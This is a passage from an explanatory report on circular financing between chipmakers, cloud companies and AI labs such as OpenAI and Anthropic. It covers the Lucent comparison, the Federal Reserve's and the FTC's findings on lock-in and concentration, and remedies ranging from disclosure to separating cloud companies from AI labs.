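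OpenAI's deals look quite different, because OpenAI uses the chips to train models and serve paying customers, and there has been no glut of idle machines. Tunguz notes that Microsoft and Amazon reported shortages of AI capacity in 2025, and Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints in August 2026. The Ohio site is harder to judge, since nobody will use computers there before 2028.

Another Nvidia programme is closer to round-tripping. Certain smaller cloud companies buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent whatever capacity they can't sell to others, usually for six years. These promises totalled $36 billion in July 2026. They are a kind of sales insurance if customers fill the machines, but if customers don't, Nvidia will have booked the sale and then paid its own customer to run equipment that nobody else wanted. Nvidia acknowledges that it may not be able to use or resell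 all the capacity. It has disclosed the programme, and the cloud companies can sell to someone else whenever they find a better price, so this isn't the kind of fraud in Smith's example. The programme could still lead to sales that real demand wouldn't support.

It's less clear whether outside money will pay for OpenAI's computing. Nvidia could do without the money circulating between the two companies more easily than OpenAI could. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 26, 2026. If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips, that would be about 8 percent of a year's sales at this rate. The same $30 billion equals two-thirds of the cash OpenAI expected to use up in 2026.

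The companies have disclosed the main terms, though unevenly. Nvidia names OpenAI when describing the Ohio guarantee, but its discussion of sales mentions only "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia doesn't name the company or disclose the amount, so investors can't work out how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on a company it also funds.

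Nvidia may have paid a fair price for its OpenAI shares, or it may have overpaid and so given OpenAI a hidden rebate. Other investors bought shares in the same round, which suggests the price was fair, although Amazon, one of the largest, also supplies OpenAI.

The present evidence doesn't support calling these deals round-tripping. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) raises a more serious concern about "artificial demand" for chips. Nvidia explains in its own filing that AI labs and smaller cloud companies want more computing than their credit can finance, and that it is helping them get it. Some of its future sales would not happen without that help. The demand is real in that the labs want the chips, but it's still uncertain whether they can pay for them over twenty years.

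### The comparison with Lucent

Lucent, the largest maker of telecom equipment in North America in 1999, lent young phone companies money to buy its products. Many of them failed when investors stopped funding the industry. Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among local phone companies between 2000 and 2003. Lucent had promised one of these companies, WinStar, $2 billion in financing. WinStar went bankrupt after Lucent refused it a final $90 million, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Over 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for customers' bad debts.

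Tunguz compares Lucent's $8.1 billion of customer financing, which was 24 percent of its revenue, with Nvidia's $110 billion, which was 67 percent of its revenue. But $100 billion of Nvidia's total was the investment in OpenAI that the companies had only outlined in a letter. Replacing it with the $30 billion that Nvidia later invested lowers the ratio to 24 percent, the same as Lucent's. Nvidia's finances have changed a good deal since then, so the table also gives figures for the summer of 2026.

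| | Financing, $ billion | Annual revenue, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | 8.1 | 33.6 | 24% |
| Nvidia in Tunguz's 2025 count | 110 | 165 | 67% |
| The same count with $30 billion for OpenAI | 40 | 165 | 24% |
| Nvidia, July 2026: all shareholdings and promised investments | 124 | 385 | 32% |
| The same plus guarantees at their maximum, including Ohio | 232.5 | 385 | 60% |

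The last two rows use four times Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. They overstate Nvidia's support for customers because its shareholdings include gains in market value and stakes in companies that may buy few of its chips, and because it will owe the full guarantees only if almost everything goes wrong. But Nvidia has become more exposed despite the failure of the $100 billion plan, since its guarantees came to $3.5 billion before August 2026.

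A customer that sells shares to its supplier has nothing to repay, so the investment can't push it into default. Lucent instead made loans to its customers and gave guarantees that, according to Tunguz, hid its true exposure. Nvidia has moved closer to Lucent's approach by guaranteeing OpenAI's rent.

Tunguz nonetheless thinks Nvidia is in a much better position. Lucent had little cash coming in, while Nvidia has plenty, and its biggest customers are highly profitable companies such as Microsoft and Google. Phone companies in 2000 had also laid far more fibre than anyone could use. These are good reasons to think Nvidia would survive a customer's failure, but they apply less to OpenAI, which lost money in 2025 and has signed contracts far larger than its revenue.

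The SEC also accused Lucent of fraudulently manipulating $1.15 billion of revenue. The alleged methods included making secret side agreements with distributors and counting equipment as sold before the distributors had found buyers. This was a separate problem from the customer loans, which would have lost money even if Lucent had kept honest accounts. Tunguz finds no sign of similar manipulation at Nvidia.

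### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve now shares Smith's second fear, that the deals tie the companies' fortunes together. Its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 is the first to include a section on borrowing for data centres. According to *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet begun, and another $2 trillion or more of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The totals cover Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

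The Fed is concerned about how such promises shift risk. A company with strong credit can support a weaker one's project without an immediate, direct effect on its own balance sheet. The developer then uses the lease to borrow. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of that debt, and the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology companies, developers, utilities and lenders involved. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio follows the same pattern, although the Fed's figures presumably exclude it because they end in the second quarter of 2026.

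The Fed cautions that the $3 trillion is undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. A 20-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $20 billion, but at an interest rate of 6 percent those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. A company that signs a lease or a take-or-pay contract also gets something to use or resell, and a guarantor may never have to pay. By comparison, the Fed governor Michael Barr expects the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

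Investors may still have trouble telling who would bear the losses if demand for AI fell short. Barr warned that this can make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". In a Fed survey of 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October 2026, 87 percent named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the May survey.

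## Lock-in, concentration and the case for separating cloud companies from AI labs

Even when a deal is reported honestly and the lab can pay, the deal may prevent the lab from changing supplier or leave the lab's rivals short of compute. Much of the evidence on both points comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

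### What the FTC found

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) came out a year later. It draws on company documents only up to September 2024, so it predates most of the contracts now in force. But it quotes internal papers in which the companies explain what they wanted from their deals.

The staff use the term "circular spending" for contracts that make a lab spend a large part of an investment on the investor's cloud. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and the lab's spending commitment. But the internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance of a large commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A cloud company also wrote that it risked little by building machines for its lab, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the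 lab ran out of money, but this is true only as long as other customers want the machines.

The cloud companies that invested also gained some influence over the labs. At least one contract gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one lab in effect couldn't release a model through its own service until the model was also available on its investor's cloud. OpenAI still has a similar obligation, under which its products normally launch first on Azure.

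All three cloud companies also develop models that compete with their partners' models, so it matters what they learn as investors. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. The labs got engineering help and discounts in return. Some of these discounts were much larger than the advertised ones, but the staff didn't know what other big customers had negotiated privately.

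The staff anonymised most of these details, so readers usually can't tell which company wrote what. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and collected no evidence from rival labs or smaller cloud companies.

Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but objected to its fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect access to compute, the cost of switching and the flow of sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. He didn't dispute the contract terms, and he wanted the FTC to prevent big technology companies from controlling AI innovators to blunt competition. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection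 and suggested examining whether contracts between these companies could restrict free speech in consumer products. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later.

### How a lab gets locked in

Lock-in starts with the take-or-pay contract. Suppose a lab must pay a cloud company $10 billion a year for computing, whether or not it uses it, and a rival offers the same computing for $7 billion. Switching would raise the lab's bill to $17 billion a year, because it would still owe the first company $10 billion. The rival can compete only for computing the lab needs beyond the minimum in its contract.

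According to press reports cited by the FTC, Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon required it to spend at least $4 billion over five years, or $800 million a year. Its current minimum averages about $11 billion a year, almost fourteen times as much.

Software also ties labs to particular chips. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, each work only with their own company's chips. A lab that changes chips has to rewrite the code that controls them and check that its models still run quickly and correctly. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and the FTC staff found a change to its public code labelled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months later. This is weak evidence of how long the move took, because OpenAI may have moved its most important work much earlier.

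When the FTC did its study, customers could use Amazon's and Google's chips only through those companies' clouds, so a lab that left either cloud also lost access to its chips. Anthropic's planned purchase of Google's chips weakens this link between chips and cloud, though it makes Anthropic more dependent on the chips.

Cloud companies may also charge customers egress fees to move data out. These probably matter less to a large lab than to an ordinary business. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, moving 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) would cost $5 million, or about 0.05% of Anthropic's average yearly minimum at Amazon. The fee alone wouldn't stop a lab from moving, though the move would take time and the lab might have to pay for storage in both clouds until it finished.

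Anthropic would find it harder to give up the customers it reaches through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which bring in almost half of its revenue.

### Several suppliers at once

Both labs have responded by buying from several suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, as well as chip deals with Nvidia and AMD. The FTC's concern about exclusivity is therefore largely out of date for OpenAI, although OpenAI gained much of its freedom to use other suppliers by promising to buy more from Azure.

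Using several suppliers reduces a lab's dependence on each. None of the three cloud contracts makes up more than 14 percent of Anthropic's total commitments. If one supplier delivers late or raises its prices, Anthropic can place its next order with another, and it already has software that runs on that supplier's chips.

But this bargaining power comes from growth. A lab that needs more computing every quarter always has a new order to offer. If it stops growing, it may need nothing beyond its minimum commitments, which it owes to every supplier at once. Spreading its orders therefore helps Anthropic if one supplier does badly, but not if Anthropic has too few customers. The suppliers also share some risks, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced AI chips.

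Funding can also limit a lab's choice of supplier. Google's further investment in Anthropic is conditional, so signing a computing contract with another supplier may affect how much money Anthropic gets from Google.

### Rivals and shared owners

Labs without such partnerships may struggle to get compute at all. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. According to an internal document quoted by the FTC, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which was "driving hoarding behavior". But a supplier would probably favour its biggest buyers in a shortage even if it owned no part of them.

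The FTC staff suggested that a cloud company might limit rivals' access to help its partner. A minority stake in the partner gives the company less reason to do this than having its own models does. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025. If it gave up $1 of profit by turning away another lab, OpenAI's value would have to rise by about $3.70 for Microsoft to break even. If Microsoft turned the lab away to help its own models, it would need a gain of only $1.

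Another problem is that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain less when one lab takes customers from the other. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees the growing stakes as hedges in case the investors' own AI work falls short, and thinks the investors avoid taking control only because that would alarm regulators. However, the labs may have had their own reasons to stay independent. The FTC staff found that some of the companies had recognised that a cloud partner might take over its lab, while others were less receptive to the idea.

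### What the authorities have done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed all three partnerships under merger law and did not open a full inquiry into any of them. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the thresholds for British sales and market share. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that British merger law covers. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control, which would have counted as a new merger. The CMA was deciding only whether it had the power to investigate, so it did not rule on whether the partnerships harmed competition.

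American officials came closer to breaking up a partnership. After a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise capital. It also argued that the sale would mainly benefit its larger competitors, including Google, which would keep its Gemini models. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

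Authorities have since paid more attention to cloud computing in general. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended considering special rules for Microsoft and Amazon. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*, the CMA thought that AI had so far had a limited influence on competition in cloud computing but expected its influence to grow, partly because of the close ties between cloud companies and labs. In March 2026 the CMA nevertheless put off the follow-up cloud investigations and opened one into Microsoft's business software. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise. Tech Policy Press reports that the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and on making their clouds work better with others.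 These would do little for a lab with a take-or-pay contract, which must pay even if it moves its work to another cloud.

The European Union may go further under its Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced inquiries into whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both should, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). Its reasons included lock-in and the way the two clouds' AI tools and partnerships attract customers, as Foo reported for Reuters. AWS warned that the decision could deter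 investment in Europe, according to ITPro, while Microsoft objected that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and Gemini.

A draft decision indicated that the EU would name AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). By December 6 the Commission still had not confirmed the designations, though two unnamed sources expected them (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*).

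Gatekeepers must not use their business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. If that rule covers a lab that runs its products on AWS or Azure, it would address the FTC staff's worry about sensitive information without forcing anyone to sell shares. The rule might not cover what a cloud company learns as a shareholder, because it concerns data from customers' use of the platform.

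### The argument for separation

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, made the general case for structural separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). A company that runs an essential platform and also competes with the businesses that depend on it has a conflict of interest. It can favour its own products, copy its customers, or use profits from the platform to subsidise its other business. Authorities can order it to treat everyone fairly, but must then detect subtle differences in price, quality and timing. Khan argues that a ban on owning both businesses is easier to enforce.

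One of her precedents is a 1906 law that stopped American railroads from carrying most goods they had produced, because railroads with coal mines had been squeezing independent mines. The Supreme Court weakened the law three years later by ruling that a railroad could still carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares. A ban on cloud companies running AI labs would have the same gap unless it also covered minority stakes.

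*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, applies this thinking to AI. It describes AI as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and everyone above depends on them. The paper proposes separating the layers, requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms, and providing publicly owned computing. A Vanderbilt law professor quoted by the FTC warned of "less innovation in the model or application layers" because cloud companies can build other people's ideas into their own products.

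The worry is bipartisan. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Trump, has described how a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through pricing, bundling or better access to compute, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). The published evidence so far shows that the cloud companies have the opportunity and some motive to do this, but not that they have withheld compute from a rival lab to protect their own models.

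### Four remedies, tested on the deals

The mildest remedy is to require suppliers to disclose how much of an investment they paid in cash and how much in credits, what conditions they attached, and how much revenue came from companies they fund. Investors could then see how much of Microsoft's early funding reached OpenAI as cloud credits and how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on OpenAI. The cost would be small, and much of this information is already public for Anthropic through its prospectus. But disclosure would not release labs from their contracts or help startups get chips.

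A ban on tying investment to purchases would directly prohibit the circular part of the deals. Amazon could no longer release money to Anthropic as Anthropic met targets for computing capacity on Amazon's cloud. A broad ban would also stop Nvidia from guaranteeing OpenAI's rent in exchange for a promise to use Nvidia's chips, and AMD from giving OpenAI shares as OpenAI buys more AMD chips.

Companies could respond by signing the investment and the purchase contract separately. A regulator would then need internal documents like the ones the FTC obtained to prove the two were linked. Even without a link, a lab might buy from its investor because it needs the chips. A supplier that can't count on extra sales may also invest less or demand more shares for its money.

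Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes would end their financial interest in the labs but leave the purchase contracts, including the minimum payments, in place. The sale would remove little voting power, since Amazon's and Google's shares carry almost no votes. It could also make Google a less friendly supplier to Anthropic, because Google would still profit from Gemini but no longer share in Anthropic's success.

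Selling would also be difficult. In September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at almost three times what Anthropic raised in its public offering. A quick sale could lower the share price, as Anthropic had warned in Google's case, though a deadline of several years would reduce that risk.

The objection that labs would lose capital is now weaker for Anthropic. In that offering, it raised slightly more for itself than the three cloud companies have invested or offered since 2023, not counting Google's earlier investments. But Anthropic could not have done this in 2023, when it was a small company with little revenue. The FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing for the labs they studied. A ban on new stakes would therefore harm young labs most, including any that might one day challenge OpenAI and Anthropic.

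Full separation would bar a company from running both a large cloud and an AI lab. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and Microsoft and Amazon would have to choose between their clouds and their own models. Of the four remedies, only this one would remove a cloud company's incentive to favour its own models, which is stronger than its incentive to favour a partner.

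One drawback of separation is that chip and model engineers would no longer work in the same company, where they can adapt each design to the other. But Amazon and Anthropic have worked together on chips as separate companies, so contracts can preserve some of this benefit. A separated cloud company could still demand a ten-year take-or-pay contract, so a separation rule would also need to limit contract terms to reduce lock-in.

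| Remedy | Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Nvidia | AMD | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals credits and funding conditions | Reveals sales that depend on OpenAI | Reveals the warrant's full conditions | Reveals more about its reliance on OpenAI |
| Ban on tying investment to purchases | Stops Amazon's capacity-linked funding | Stops the Ohio guarantee if the ban covers guarantees | Stops the warrant if the ban covers shares given to buyers | No effect, since Oracle did not invest |
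| Sale of stakes | Ends their shareholdings in labs | Applies only if the rule covers chipmakers | No effect, since AMD holds no OpenAI shares | No effect |
| Full separation of cloud and models | Forces each to give up one business | Applies only if the rule covers chipmakers | Applies only if the rule covers chipmakers | Little effect, since Oracle is mainly a supplier |

A rule separating cloud companies from AI labs would therefore miss much of OpenAI's financing, and chipmakers are also moving into other parts of the AI industry. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing open AI models, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase could tie developers to Nvidia's chips, according to Bologa. Nvidia says it will keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate,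 warning that Europe could go from depending on a few companies' models to depending on one company's chips.
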